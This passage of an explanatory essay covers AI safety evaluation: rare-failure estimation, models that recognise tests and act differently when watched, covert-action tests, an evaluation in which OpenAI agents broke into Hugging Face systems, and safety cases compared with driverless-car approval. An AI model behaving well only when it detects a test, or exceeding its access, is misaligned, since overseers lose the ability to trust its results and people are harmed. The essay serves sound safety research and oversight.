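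Developers need a fair way to compare these methods' errors, since an overestimate wastes auditors' time and an underestimate can hide a danger. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a score that lets the developer penalise underestimates more heavily and also works when a method estimates the risk as exactly zero.

### When a model recognises the test

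All of these forecasts assume that the model responds to a test query as it would to the same query from a user. A model with *evaluation awareness* can tell that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of this ability, explains that this awareness can bias results in either direction. The model may behave well because someone is checking, or badly because it concludes that actions in a simulation have no consequences.

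A language model can learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars that could also do this, but engineers had deliberately programmed their software to recognise emissions tests and reduce pollution during them.

Suppose the agent recognises 8,000 of the 10,000 deletion tests as tests and is always careful in those. Only the other 2,000 are evidence about normal use, so the upper confidence bound rises from 3 to 15 failures per 10,000 tasks. If the agent recognises every test, no number of further tests of the same kind would help. The developer also rarely knows which tests the agent recognised.

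Researchers can look inside a model for signs that it recognizes tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to separate test prompts from deployment prompts. Given one random prompt of each kind, the best probe for each of the six models would identify the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models therefore represent some difference between the two sets of prompts, but it could partly be a difference in topic or style, and a model may hold the information without using it.

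Testers can also ask the model directly whether a transcript comes from a test. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes an earlier study in which frontier models identified test transcripts better than chance, although the best model did worse than a simple human baseline. Newer models may do better.

A method that takes fewer resources is to count how often a model mentions being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares this rate in safety tests with the rate in real use of Beam, a language model. The rates were similar, except in a test of attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules. This is mildly reassuring, but the report warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

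More realistic tests can help, up to a point. The UK's AI Security Institute collected records of its own staff using a coding agent to compare its tests with real work. Its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates clues in the test environment, such as an implausible set of files, from clues in the task. Engineers can fix the files, but many of the most serious risks arise in high-stakes tasks that agents probably do not do yet, so the task itself can be a sign of a test. A cut-in on a test track does not have this problem, because cut-ins also happen every day on real roads.

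Recognising a test matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence that it does is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which the rate of complying with requests differed by more than 1% between the study's two conditions for only five of 25 models. It cites another in which models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested. However, *Xeno-Interpretability* cites tests for covert actions in which models misbehaved less when they reasoned about being tested, and more when researchers removed that reasoning.

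A gap of 1%, or 100 in 10,000, is over 30 times the bound from 10,000 clean tests. A study that can only detect gaps that large cannot show that the bound holds in real use.

Developers therefore need evidence from use as well. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some employees access to a model built for long tasks. This use revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access. It is unclear whether the model had recognised the earlier tests, since tests can also miss failures that nobody thought of.

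### OpenAI's safety cases for training

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Anthropic published sketches of safety cases the same year. It thought that a mathematical guarantee was probably infeasible, but that a safety case should ideally support a bound on the probability of catastrophe.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. An agent with access to tools can do harm during training, before its release. In July 2026, during an evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

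OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the guidelines cover only training, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), however, defines safety cases in terms of deployment. OpenAI's proposal is meant to show that training is safe, which is necessary but provides little evidence that the finished model is safe to deploy.

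In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists the proposal's main headings. The table compares the proposal with the evidence a driverless car needs under the UN rules.

| | Driverless car | OpenAI's guidelines for training |
|---|---|---|
| Activity covered | Driving in a stated operating domain | Reinforcement learning, before release |
| Standard | At least as safe as a competent and careful driver | Limits on some measurements, including how often the model recognises tests |
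| Evidence that tests represent use | Scenario coverage and simulator credibility | Measurements of test recognition, checks against past runs and worst-case stress tests |
| Who approves | An approval authority | The company's research lead, head of safety and chief scientist |
| Response to problems | Reports to the authorities | Live monitoring that can pause a run, then an investigation and public disclosure |

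The limit on test recognition is a good idea that car testing has not required. It works like a requirement for simulator credibility, because if a model exceeds the limit, its other test results may not be reliable. The guidelines also call for written dissents, which resemble the defeaters in a car's safety case.

Neither The Indian Express nor Mowshowitz mentions a maximum failure rate. UL 4600 doesn't set one for cars either, but it requires the developer to choose one and defend it. Without a rate, a company could complete every item on the list and still not know whether it was 10,000 tests short or 3 billion short. Mowshowitz thinks fully following the guidelines would be a great improvement but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also worries about relying on a list of risks.

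OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says that the company has since introduced safety cases and that a model must pass one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before public release. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on capability, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before building more powerful systems, and the first limit would depend on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. This would be closer to an acceptance criterion, since developers would agree on what evidence was needed before they had a new model to defend.

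OpenAI has also invited outsiders to check some of its claims. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the company signed agreements with four organisations in November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people work inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developers' intentions, and whether monitors would detect such behaviour. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, although OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Apollo will publish its conclusions in two reports, whereas a European approval authority can refuse to let a car be sold.
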